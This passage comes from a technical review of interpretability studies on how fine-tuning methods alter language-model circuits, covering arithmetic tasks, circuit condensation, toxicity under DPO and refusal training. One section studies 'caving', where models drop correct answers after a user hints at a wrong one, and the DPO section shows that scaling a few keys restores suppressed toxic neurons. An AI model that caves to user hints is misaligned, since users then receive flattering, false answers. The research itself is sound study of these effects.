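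| Values of a linear function | *y* = 5*x* + 201 | 32.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% |

The researchers trained the model on 80% of the examples and used the rest to test it and find its circuits. They ran EAP-IG on the base model and ten later checkpoints, each time keeping the 5% of edges with the highest scores. Hanna and colleagues had needed only 1–2%, but these tasks were harder and the model was larger.

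On most tasks, the circuits reproduced more than 80% of the model's performance at every checkpoint. The only exception among the five main tasks was addition and subtraction, at 77.5% in the base model. Faithfulness compares the circuit with the model, not with the right answers, so a circuit that reproduces the model's mistakes scores well. This is how the model can have a faithful circuit for sequences while getting 84% of them wrong. The first search therefore found the parts that produce mostly wrong answers and the last search found the parts that produce mostly right ones, which may explain some of the difference between the two circuits.

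Wang and colleagues also tested whether EAP-IG finds anything consistent in a model that fails the task. They altered between 10% and 90% of the prompts, for example by turning 7 + 12 into 7 + 15 or 12 + 7 into 12 − 7. They then searched for the circuit again and computed the Jaccard index of the old and new edges. The old and new circuits overlapped more in the base and fine-tuned models than in a randomly initialised model. So the search finds something that pretraining created, even when the model answers incorrectly. They call this property robustness, but the test changes only the prompts, not the weights.

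### Which parts changed

To measure change during training, Wang and colleagues counted the nodes or edges that entered or left the circuit between one checkpoint and the next. They divided each count by the size of the first circuit and averaged over all *n* transitions:

change rate = (100%/*n*) × Σₜ (changes from checkpoint *t* to *t* + 1) / *S*₀

Here *S*₀ is the number of nodes or edges in the first circuit. For addition and subtraction, sequences, and least common multiples, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Both kinds of change became rarer as training went on.

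Most of the edges that entered or left the circuits were in the middle layers. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers changed little. The circuits for the other tasks used the later layers more than the addition and subtraction circuits did.

Edges changed more than nodes with every fine-tuning method the researchers tested. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and two other light methods: AdaLoRA, which divides the rank among weight matrices during training, and IA3, which trains only factors that scale activations. IA3 changed both edges and nodes the least, which the researchers attribute to its small number of trainable parameters.

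The IA3 result helps clarify what a "new" edge is. In a transformer, every component can already influence every later one through the residual stream, so fine-tuning doesn't create edges. The search lists only the edges whose estimated effect is large enough, so an edge can enter the list because training has amplified an existing signal.

The researchers repeated the experiment on addition and subtraction with GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Edges again changed more than nodes, and the change rates were highest in OPT-6.7B, the largest model. But the three models come from different families, so size may not be the reason.

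### Testing the finding

The change rate doesn't distinguish lasting changes from temporary ones. Suppose a circuit has 100 edges, and at each of ten transitions five edges leave and five others enter, giving a change rate of 10%. If five different original edges leave each time and none return, only 50 of the original edges remain after ten transitions, and the Jaccard index of the first and last circuits is 50/150, or 0.33. But if the same five edges are replaced at one transition and restored at the next, the last circuit is identical to the first. Temporary changes can't fully explain the observed change rate, because the researchers also compared the first and last circuits directly and found many edges added and removed.

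Nodes also change less than edges almost by definition, because a node stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does. If every edge has a 30% chance of dropping out, regardless of its function, a node with one edge leaves 30% of the time, a node with two edges 9% of the time, and a node with three edges 2.7% of the time. In a circuit with equal numbers of each type, 13.9% of nodes leave on average. Edges in this example drop out about twice as often as nodes only because a node has to lose all its edges to leave.

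Real circuits have many more edges per node. If we count edges as Hanna and colleagues do, Pythia-1.4B has about 231,000, and a 5% circuit has about 11,600 edges among roughly 410 nodes. A typical node could lose most of its edges and stay in the circuit. By this reasoning, a ratio of two or three is not surprising, because random loss of edges could easily produce a larger one.

Edges with effects near the cut-off can also flip in or out of the circuit. A looser cut-off, such as 5% instead of 1–2%, probably makes these flips more common because it includes more edges with weak effects. Changes may also become rarer late in training just because the weights move less between checkpoints, so fewer edges cross the cut-off.

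One could test how much of this comes from the search by running EAP-IG on the unchanged base model with several samples of prompts and computing the same two rates. If edges still changed two or three times as often as nodes, the ratio would not be evidence of an effect of fine-tuning. The noise could be substantial, since circuits varied considerably in the unchanged models that Méloux and colleagues examined. Wang and colleagues took their prompts from the same held-out set throughout, which should remove much of the sampling noise, but not the sensitivity near the cut-off. To measure that sensitivity, one could train the model for equally long on unrelated text and count how many edges enter or leave the arithmetic circuit.

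Some evidence suggests that the edge changes are more than noise. The researchers used them to design CircuitLoRA, a version of LoRA that gives a higher rank to the five layers whose edges changed the most. If the changes were only noise, giving these layers a higher rank should work no better than giving it to five random ones. The table compares the two choices of layers, both with rank 32 in the selected layers and rank 8 elsewhere.

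| Task | Layers with the most edge change | Random layers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, up to 300 | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Multiplication and division | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Sequences | 92.2% | 81.7% |
| Least common multiple | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| Linear functions | 99.4% | 97.7% |

The average gain is 4.0 percentage points, though most of it comes from two tasks. The edge changes therefore seem to partly indicate where training matters. But they cluster in the middle layers, where extra rank might help whatever the circuit looks like. A better control would add rank to five middle layers chosen without circuit analysis. The method also needs a full fine-tuning run before it can select its layers.

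### A new task or a different measure?

Wang and colleagues contrast their result with those of Prakash and colleagues and Chhabra and colleagues, whose circuits mostly kept their heads and added new ones. The studies largely agree on nodes, so the disagreement is about edges. The two earlier studies described their circuits mainly as groups of heads with particular roles, so many of the edges between those heads could have changed without affecting the comparison.

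The studies differ in both the task and the measure:

| | Run the old circuit in the new model | Search again and compare |
|---|---|---|
| Task that the base model can do | Old heads mostly keep working | Most old heads return and new ones join |
| Task that the base model mostly fails | No test in these studies | Most nodes return, but many edges differ |

To fill the gap, one could take the fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, keep only the 5% of edges in the base model's circuit, patch all the others, and measure arithmetic accuracy. If accuracy stayed high, the edges that left the circuit would be largely interchangeable with those that replaced them. If accuracy collapsed but recovered when all edges among the old nodes were unpatched, fine-tuning would have moved the computation to other connections between the same nodes.

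One could also count edge changes on a familiar task, such as IOI in GPT-2 small. If edges changed as often as in the arithmetic experiments, the measure would explain the apparent disagreement. If they changed much less often, the novelty of the task would be the more likely reason. The addition tasks allow a similar comparison within one model, since starting accuracy falls from 46.9% to 9.9% as the numbers get larger. Wang and colleagues note that the edges of the fine-tuned circuits become more concentrated as the numbers grow, but they don't relate the change rate to starting accuracy.

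Both factors probably contribute. Training on a new task is more likely to change the computation, and comparing edges reveals small changes that don't show up when comparing nodes.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits for different tasks overlap heavily, so the stable nodes are also weaker evidence of a surviving mechanism than they seem. In Pythia-1.4B, even the edges overlap. Of the 100 highest-scoring edges for addition and subtraction, 51 were also in the top 100 for multiplication and division, and 42 were in the top 100 for sequences.

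### Heads that trade roles

A circuit's edges can also change because one head takes over another's function. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) observed this during pretraining. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using checkpoints saved throughout training on 300 billion tokens. The four tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

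In Pythia-160m, one head in layer 4 began to work as a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Near the end of training, the model's main successor head lost this behaviour while another head became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly level throughout.

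Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit at the end of training and tested its three steps at earlier checkpoints to find out whether the algorithm had also changed. The steps are largely the same as in GPT-2 small: detecting the repeated name, steering attention away from it and copying the other name. In the Pythia models, induction heads, which continue earlier patterns in the text, also help detect the repeated name, and copy-suppression heads lower its score.

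For each step, they used path patching to ablate the heads expected to carry it out. They then divided the effect by that of ablating every component that could have influenced the same point. A score near 100% means the expected heads account for nearly all of the total effect. Scores for the last step stayed above 70%, and those for the others were generally above 50%. None of the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters showed a dramatic shift once the circuit had formed.

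The researchers identified the heads afresh at each checkpoint, by their behaviour and their effect on the output. The scores therefore show that each role continued to be filled, but not that the same heads filled it. A transfer test requires a stricter kind of stability, since a fixed list of heads from an early checkpoint could fail later even if the model still used the same algorithm.

They measured the overlap of nodes separately, using a Jaccard index between the circuit at each checkpoint and earlier ones. They smoothed the index over time by giving half the weight to the newest value. Overlap was generally higher and steadier in the larger models, but the circuit for "he" and "she" sometimes changed considerably even late in training. Smoothing hides brief swaps. Because they searched for the smallest adequate circuit, the index also falls when only the circuit's size changes, and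 that size fluctuated, sometimes a lot.

A single change of role can look like extensive rewiring. Suppose four S-Inhibition Heads feed one Name Mover Head, which feeds the output. If a head from outside the circuit takes over as the Name Mover, the change replaces one node but five edges. If the new Name Mover was already in the circuit in another role, the edges change but no node enters. The algorithm stays the same in both cases. Some of the edge changes that Wang and colleagues found could be of this kind, although they didn't test the roles of individual heads.

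Heads have far more time to trade roles during pretraining than during fine-tuning. The Name Mover in layer 4 kept its role for some 26 billion tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues trained on at most 4,000 short prompts per main task, for two to four epochs. But fine-tuning also changes the data abruptly, while pretraining data stay broadly the same. We therefore can't infer from the IOI result how often heads trade roles during fine-tuning. The result also comes from one family of models and a simple task, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

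### Training a circuit to shrink

If fine-tuning can move a behaviour to other edges, it should be possible to steer the move. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, a preprint, trains a model so that fewer edges carry a chosen behaviour. The procedure starts with all edges open and repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG.
2. Close the weakest 30%, so that they carry activations from a corrupted prompt.
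3. Train a LoRA adapter until the model's output through the remaining edges matches the original model's output.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity on a mixed set of other texts rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar applied this to four tasks in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, 32 combinations in all. He also ran the same search with the weights frozen. The frozen model's circuit was larger in 29 of the 32 cases, and 7.4 times as large on average. Since the two searches differed only in whether the weights could change, the weight updates must account for most of the reduction in circuit size.

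For IOI in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit had 58 edges, compared with 256 for a frozen circuit of the same accuracy. Of its 24 heads, 17 are among the 26 in the original IOI analysis, including all three main Name Mover Heads. Much of the known mechanism therefore remained but needed fewer connections.

The condensed circuits mostly used edges that already mattered. In the median case, a circuit found in the original model contained every edge of the condensed one, but would have contained only 8% of a random set of edges of the same size. Training had concentrated the behaviour on a subset of the old connections. These edges may no longer carry the same information, because their weights have changed.

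Circuits were also smaller after ordinary SFT. After standard LoRA training on the task, EAP-IG found circuits about half the size of the base model's, and they were smaller in 24 of the 32 cases. Some of this reduction may come from the selection rule, which was to take the smallest circuit that stayed within 5 points of the full model's accuracy. Fine-tuning often widens the gap between the right and wrong answers, as it did in GPT-2 small on IOI, and a model with a wider gap can lose more edges before it makes mistakes.

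This affects how we read the other studies, because a circuit that merely shrinks has a lower Jaccard index even if it gains no new edges. Separately, if a fine-tuned model needs only half as many edges as before, a search that always keeps the top 5% fills the remaining places with weak edges, which are the most likely to flip. We don't know whether this happened in Pythia-1.4B, but comparing the smallest adequate circuits as well as the top 5% would help us find out.

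Repeated training runs give some idea of how much chance affects the circuit. When Senthil Kumar condensed the same model with different random seeds, the median edge overlap between circuits ranged from 0.53 for IOI to 0.83 for induction (continuing a repeated pattern). The smaller circuit usually lay almost entirely inside the larger one. These figures combine randomness from training and from the search, so they can't replace a baseline on an unchanged model. But they show that runs with the same starting weights and goal can end with noticeably different lists of edges.

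Condensation also made the models somewhat worse at other tasks. With all edges open, perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, rose by a median of 9%, and by 74% in the worst case. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. The 5% limit on perplexity didn't prevent these losses because it applied only to the mixed texts that the procedure monitored. Ordinary SFT raised perplexity on those mixed texts by 37%.

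### Predicting the later circuit

Some methods locate the parameters important to a task and then train only those. If training changes which parameters matter, an analysis of the base model may select the wrong ones. Chen, Zhu and Wang (*Beyond Static Interpretability*, 2026) try to predict which parameters will matter after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

They start from an attribution score *E*, which estimates how much the output would change if we patched one part of the model. Let *θ* be the base model's weights and *S*(*θ*) the gradient of the score with respect to them, which describes how the score responds to small weight changes. A short trial run on 1% of the training data, at 1% of the usual learning rate, gives a small update *Δ*. The method assumes that full training would continue in the same direction for *K* times the distance, and estimates the later score as

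*E*(after) ≈ *E*(*θ*) + ½ [*S*(*θ*) + *S*(*θ* + *KΔ*)] · *KΔ*

For example, suppose a part's score is the square of a single weight *w*, which is 1 in the base model and will be 2 after training, so the score will rise from 1 to 4. If the trial run moves *w* to 1.01, the score there is only 1.02. With *K* = 100, the gradients at the start and end are 2 and 4, and the formula gives 1 + ½(2 + 4) × 1 = 4. Real scores are less regular, and nobody knows the right *K* in advance, so Chen and colleagues average the results over ten random values.

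They tested the predictions mostly by using them to guide training. In one version, they updated only the 20% of individual weights with the highest scores. In the other, they gave higher LoRA ranks to the weight matrices with higher scores. The table shows Mistral-7B's resulting accuracy on logic and arithmetic.

| Source of the scores | Single weights, logic | Single weights, arithmetic | Matrices, logic | Matrices, arithmetic |
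|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 88.3% | 43.8% | 99.6% | 76.4% |
| Base model | 87.5% | 55.8% | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| Model after the trial run | 92.8% | 87.2% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Predicted later model | 98.5% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On the logic task, scores from the base model were no better than choosing at random. On arithmetic they helped, but far less than scores taken after the trial run, even though that run barely changed the weights. The full prediction gave a further clear improvement for single weights but almost none for whole matrices. The gap between the base model's scores and the prediction was also smaller for matrices, which fits the idea that coarse parts keep their importance better than fine ones.

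This evidence is indirect, because the parameters that are useful to train may not be the ones that produce the behaviour afterwards. The arithmetic task is also easier than it sounds, because it is multiple-choice and some of the wrong options are either strings of letters or numbers of a very different size, so a model can often find the answer without adding exactly. Updating all the weights, with no selection, reached only 15.7% on arithmetic, so the training settings may have suited some of the methods much better than others.

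In one direct comparison, Chen and colleagues checked how many of the 50 components predicted to rank highest were also in the top 50 after full fine-tuning. The overlap grew as they reduced the trial run's data towards 1%, but fell when they used only one or two examples. However, this test used IOI, which even GPT-2 small can do before any fine-tuning. The method also ranks weights and components rather than edges, so it doesn't predict which connections will change.

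Wang and colleagues tried a simpler prediction about edges. They combined the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division, and compared the result with the circuit for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, of which Pythia-1.4B solved only 0.9% before fine-tuning. The combined circuit shared 69 of its top 100 edges with the two-step circuit, while the circuits for the two simpler tasks shared 51 of their top 100 with each other. Using the combined circuit to choose the high-rank LoRA layers gave an accuracy of 65.5%, compared with 67.2% for the two-step task's own circuit and 62.3% for random layers. A fairer test would compare each simpler task's circuit separately with the two-step circuit, since one alone might predict it almost as well as the combination.

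## Do imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning affect circuits differently?

SFT, DPO and RL use different training signals, so they could change a model's circuits in different ways. A fair test would use each method to train a separate copy of the same model on the same examples, and stop when each copy had changed by the same amount. The available studies each miss at least one of these conditions, so the differences they find may come from the data or the size of the update.

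### How many weights each method changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten language models before and after RL. Training had changed only 5–30% of the weights and left the rest effectively the same. The result held for seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO (classified in the paper as RL). GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely, while PPO compares each answer's score with the score a second network predicts.

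SFT seems to change far more weights than RL. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, RL left 70–95% of the weights unchanged within a tolerance, while SFT left about 5–15% unchanged. The SFT result is less certain because one sentence in the paper gives the share of weights that SFT changed as about 10%, which contradicts the paper's chart.

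An update that changes few weights can still move a circuit. Suppose an update's entries are random with standard deviation *s*, which typically moves an edge by *s*. If only 20% of the entries change, each by as much as before, the edge still moves by √0.2 × *s*, or 45% as far. Mukherjee and colleagues also found these sparse changes in nearly every weight matrix, and most of the updates had close to full rank. The changes from RL were therefore not confined to a few layers or to a low-rank part of each matrix.

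Some of the sparsity of RL updates may come from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values differ by about 0.4–0.8%. If training changes a weight by 0.1%, the stored value may not change. An RL update can therefore look sparse because most of its changes are tiny. If a circuit changes less under RL than under SFT, we need to check whether a smaller SFT update would have changed it just as little.

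### Bypassing weights that stay in place

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), DPO greatly changed a model's behaviour while barely changing its weights. The researchers studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model. They wrote the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(*x*) = Σᵢ σ(*x*·*k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

Here *x* is the residual stream and σ is the activation function. Each neuron has a key *k*ᵢ, which determines when it is active, and a value *v*ᵢ, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments and looked for neurons whose values pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weight vector. Subtracting one of these values from the stream in the last layer lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305.

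They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered toxicity to 0.208. All parameters, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. But the residual stream had shifted slightly by the time it reached these neurons, so *x*·*k*ᵢ was lower and they were less active.

Most of the shift in the stream came from inactive neurons in earlier layers. GPT-2 uses GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU that gives inactive neurons a slightly negative output. If such a neuron's value moves slightly in one direction, the stream shifts slightly in the opposite direction, and these shifts can add up to a large one. Twelve layers of GPT-2 medium have 49,152 MLP neurons. If each had an activation of −0.1 and its value moved by 0.0001 in the same direction, the stream would shift by about 0.5. The updates are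 aligned, as in the earlier calculation, but here the change is spread over thousands of neurons.

To check whether the toxic neurons still worked, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven of them by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its original level, while perplexity hardly changed. The neurons had therefore kept their function, but the DPO model used them less. A circuit search on the DPO model would probably rank them lower, which someone could mistake for their removal. However, a tenfold boost is large, so the test doesn't prove that the shift in the residual stream was the only thing DPO changed.

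Lee and colleagues contrast this with the SFT models of Jain and colleagues, which learned a thin wrapper around an old ability. They conjecture that the difference comes from a KL penalty, a term common in preference training that penalises outputs that differ from the original model's. This penalty might favour many small changes over a few large ones. But they didn't train GPT-2 medium with SFT for comparison, and the main experiments of Jain and colleagues used small transformers on artificial tasks, so the model or the task could explain the difference just as well.

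### SFT and RL on science questions

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and RL directly. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 576 attention heads, to answer science questions and searched for circuits in the base, SFT and RL models. The search gives each head a mask between 0 and 1 that blends its activations on one prompt with those on another. It then adjusts the masks to make the second prompt's answer likely while using as few heads as possible.

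The base model's circuit had 297 heads. The SFT model's circuit contained about 52% of them and the RL model's about 68%. But each new circuit contained about half of the model's heads, so a random set of the same size would also contain about half of the base circuit.

| | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the new circuit | about 265 | about 296 |
| Share of the base circuit expected by chance | 46% | 51% |
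| Share of the base circuit found | 52% | 68% |
| Difference | 6 points | 17 points |

The hypergeometric distribution gives a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for both overlaps, so the SFT overlap is about three standard deviations above chance and the RL overlap about eight. About 5 of the 16 points between the methods are due to RL's larger circuit, but RL's overlap is still higher after accounting for this. Noise in the search also lowers the overlap. If two searches on the unchanged base model shared only 70% of their heads, an overlap of 68% would mean that RL had changed almost nothing.

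The training setup also makes the result hard to interpret. The researchers say they trained the SFT model first and then continued from it with RL, so RL could not have preserved heads that SFT had already removed from the circuit. If the two overlaps come from these consecutive stages, at least 16% of the base circuit, or about 48 heads, must have returned during RL. This could be a real recovery, like the one Chhabra and colleagues saw when they retrained corrupted models on correct sentences, or the circuit searches may have given inconsistent results. However, a chart of circuit overlap during training shows both methods starting at 100%, as if each had started from the base model.

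In the runs shown in that chart, SFT kept 63.5% of the base circuit after one pass through the data and 59.0% after two. RL kept 69.8% and then 72.5%. RL again kept more of the circuit than SFT, but the final SFT figure is 7 points higher than the earlier 52%, and the final RL figure is 4.5 points higher than before. We can't work out how much of this overlap is due to chance without knowing the sizes of these circuits.

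SFT also learned the task faster, so Rojas Nunez and colleagues grouped the models by their accuracy on the science questions. The two methods kept similar shares of the base circuit at low accuracy, but the gap reached 15.8 points at the highest accuracy. Comparing models at similar accuracy is fairer than comparing them after equal training time, although the groups are broad and the study covers only one model.

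The researchers suggest that preserving circuits helps RL models retain older abilities. But they searched for the circuits with chemistry questions, which are close to the training task, so the overlap is weak evidence about the circuits behind those older abilities. Neither method clearly preserved the most important heads. The correlation between a head's importance in the base model and the change in its mask was −0.125 for SFT and 0.022 for RL. The RL run used no KL penalty, so a KL penalty can't explain the larger overlap in this experiment. The RL model's outputs also ended up further from the base model's than the SFT model's did.

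### One circuit through several stages of training

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in the October preprint *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed one mechanism from pretraining to the final RL stage. They studied why a model gives up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, as when it switches to option B in a multiple-choice question after the user adds "I think the answer is B." They call the hint a cue and the switch caving. Their other cues were a false earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier example in which the same question has a wrong label.

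To find the responsible heads, they took questions on which a cue had changed the answer. They patched one head at a time at the last token, replacing its output with its output on the same question without the cue, and counted how many answers changed back. They then patched the best eight heads together on other questions. This reversed 92% of the changed answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The Llama figure may be slightly too high, because a fifth of its test cases were also used to select the heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the best eight heads reversed only 44%, so the mechanism is more spread out in that model.

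All of these models had already been through post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. If post-training had built caving into these heads, restoring their base-model weights should reduce it. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for six important heads into Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. They tested it on questions chosen because an assistant model caved on them. Tulu followed the cue 80% of the time before the copy and 81–82% after. As a check on the method, they copied the first 12 layers of the SFT model into the base model, which raised caving from 21% to 90%.

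So the copied weights don't explain the SFT model's caving. The heads could still behave differently after fine-tuning if their inputs have changed, as in the DPO experiment on toxicity.

The Llama base model already caved before post-training. In plain text, which both models can read, it caved on 75% of the questions and its assistant version on 58%. Researchers usually test for caving in a chat format, where the base model caved on 0% and the assistant on 48%, which made post-training seem to create the behavior. But the base model answered few questions correctly in the chat format, so that comparison had only 40 questions.

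A small amount of SFT was enough to produce caving in the chat format. After the researchers fine-tuned the Llama base model with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, it followed the cue 86–94% of the time. This was more often than the Tulu SFT model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. The eight heads found earlier in the Llama assistant reversed 54–73% of the changed answers, compared with at most 3% for random heads. Training on 200 code examples produced similar caving, but the same heads reversed only 37–58% of the changed answers.

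Placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's caving rate from 22% to 69% without training. In a separate test, the same text without chat roles had much less effect. SFT may therefore activate these heads mainly by teaching the model to work in a chat format, rather than through anything specific to imitation.

### What the RL stage added

The Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 model series have public checkpoints from after DPO and after the RL stage that followed, which rewards answers that a program can verify. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a cue suggesting a wrong option raised that option's probability. This effect was larger after RL than after DPO in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of these increases were statistically significant. On one set of questions, it grew by about 7.5 percentage points in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

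To locate the change, they swapped attention patterns between the two checkpoints:

1. Run the RL checkpoint on a prompt and save the attention patterns in six middle layers.
2. Run the DPO checkpoint on the same prompt, but use the saved patterns in those layers. Everything else in the DPO checkpoint stays the same.
3. Measure how far the cue's effect moves towards its level in the RL checkpoint.

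For example, if a cue adds 30 percentage points to the wrong option's probability after DPO and 38 after RL, a swap that raises the DPO checkpoint's figure to 35.6 has moved 70% of the difference. Actual swaps, in either direction between the two checkpoints, moved 72–73% in Tulu-3-8B (57 questions) and 61–62% in OLMo-2-7B (54 questions). These results suggest that RL changed the cue's effect largely by changing where the middle layers attend.

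However, the first control test in Tulu failed. The researchers had decided in advance that the six middle layers should move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set. But random sets that included layer 17, which contains one of the most important heads in the circuit, moved 63–74%, about as much as the middle layers. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model, leaving out the middle layers and the layers with important heads. None of these sets moved as much as 30% in either direction.

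They had also set the rule for the second test in advance, but they decided to exclude layer 17 based on the same questions they then used to test the new sets. Swapping layer 17 alone moved 64–68% of the difference. The results therefore link the change to the general region of the circuit, but don't show that the six middle layers have a unique role.

The only comparison without an increase was in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, where the cue's effect changed by −0.1 points after RL, which is within the margin of error. But the RL update, relative to the weights, was 45 times smaller than in the 8-billion-parameter model (about 0.0016% compared with 0.07%). We can't tell from this result whether RL affects large models less, because this model's weights hardly changed.

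Even in the smaller models, we can't attribute the change to RL itself. The RL checkpoints received extra training on different data, and no comparison model continued with DPO for as long. Differences in the overall training recipe also had larger effects than the RL stage. Meta's assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B started from the same base model as Tulu-3-8B, but cues affected it 15–16 points less than they affected the final Tulu model, a gap at least twice the increase from the RL stage on the same sets of questions.

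### Strong behavioural changes with the same heads

In another preprint, *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained nine versions of the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct: five with GRPO, three with SFT and one with DPO. They then measured how often each version relied on evidence in the prompt when that evidence contradicted something the model had memorised.

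In six of the versions, they removed each of the model's 336 heads in turn and listed the eight with the largest effect on this behaviour. The two GRPO versions had the same top eight as the starting model, while the three SFT versions and the DPO version each had seven of them. Two random sets of eight heads would share about 0.2 heads on average. The heads were also fairly specific to the behaviour. Removing them lowered the logit difference by 6.76 on questions with conflicting evidence, but by 0.35 on similar questions that tested memory alone.

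The training methods changed the behaviour by different amounts. On examples like its own training data, DPO raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 58.6% to 96.4%. On a separate test, the share was 55.8% in the starting model, 56.9% after ordinary GRPO, 62.0% after SFT on conflicting evidence and 64.6% after DPO. The DPO result is good evidence that a behaviour can change greatly while almost all of its main heads stay the same. The GRPO result is weaker evidence of stability because GRPO barely changed the behaviour.

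The training data could explain part of this difference. Four of the five GRPO versions trained on ordinary questions, with rewards that didn't directly target the behaviour. The fifth trained on conflicting evidence and was rewarded for following it, but gained only 0.8 points. Gupta and Gupta found that on 61% of the training questions, all eight sampled answers received the same reward. These questions provided no signal, because GRPO learns from differences between the rewards. RL can therefore leave a circuit almost unchanged because the model learned little, which isn't evidence that RL is a gentler method.

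### Refusing harmful requests

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tried to hold the data fixed as well. They trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, using three methods: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first explain why a request is safe or harmful, and ORPO, a preference method that, unlike DPO, doesn't compare the model with a frozen copy. They then patched activations between 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find the components that affect refusal. The table gives some of the largest effects, with positive numbers for components that promote refusal and negative numbers for those that work against it.

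| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head 25 in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | Spread over several MLP layers |
| Gemma-2-9B | Similar in all tested components (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLP in layer 39 (−0.44) | Similar in all tested components (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLP layers promote refusal | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

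The methods differed partly in how strong an effect the same components had. Head 25 worked against refusal in all three versions of Llama, but its effect was −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after SFT with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. The base model also mattered, since MLP layers dominated in Qwen whatever the training method.

In Gemma, the circuits after SFT and ORPO looked alike, while SFT with reasoning produced a different one. Both versions of SFT use imitation and differ only in the training text, so in this case the content of the data had a larger effect than the choice between imitation and preference training. When a model reasons first, the point at which it either refuses or complies may also come later in its answer, which could by itself change the measured circuit.

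The comparison with ORPO is less controlled than it seems. Nguyen and colleagues say they matched the training data, but the SFT models trained on 20,000 prompts, 16,000 of them harmless, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset. Some rankings of components were also unstable. When the researchers resampled the prompts for Gemma, the rankings correlated at only 0.45 after SFT and 0.39 after ORPO, compared with 0.93 after SFT with reasoning. This is partly because small errors can reorder components with similar effects. The exact order of Gemma's components after SFT or ORPO therefore means little, although the contrast between even and uneven effects is more informative.

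### Stronger edges after RL

Most of these studies compare heads or whole layers. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) instead compared edges between whole attention and MLP blocks. They used maths problems that both models in a pair had solved, and scored each edge by its effect on the model's loss on its own answer. They calculated these scores with plain EAP, using zero instead of activations from a corrupted prompt.

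Researchers compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of an SFT model and a version trained further, two with GRPO, one with PPO and one with DPO. They conclude that GRPO and PPO strengthened edges on average and spread the strength over more of them, while DPO had weaker or inconsistent effects.

The results for average edge strength are mixed. On the MATH problem set, GRPO made the average edge in DeepSeek-Math 4–19% stronger, depending on how much of each answer the researchers analysed. In the DPO pair, the change ranged from −4% to +2%. But on College Math, edges in the same GRPO model became slightly weaker in three of four settings, with changes from −6% to +2%, close to the DPO result. On MATH, DPO also spread the strength more evenly by one of the two measures, though less than GRPO did in DeepSeek-Math.

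The only DPO model was a version of Qwen2.5, and its SFT counterpart doesn't appear in any of the other pairs, so we can't separate the effect of DPO from the effects of the model or its training data. One could separate them by training the same SFT model separately with DPO and GRPO on the same problems. We also can't tell from the averages whether the same edges stayed important, since a model's edges could become stronger overall while different ones became the most important.

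### Method, data or size of the update?

The evidence that the training method itself affects circuits is weak. The clearest difference, between SFT and RL in the study by Rojas Nunez and colleagues, remains after we allow for chance. But it comes from one model whose training setup is unclear, and the study doesn't measure how much the search varies by itself.

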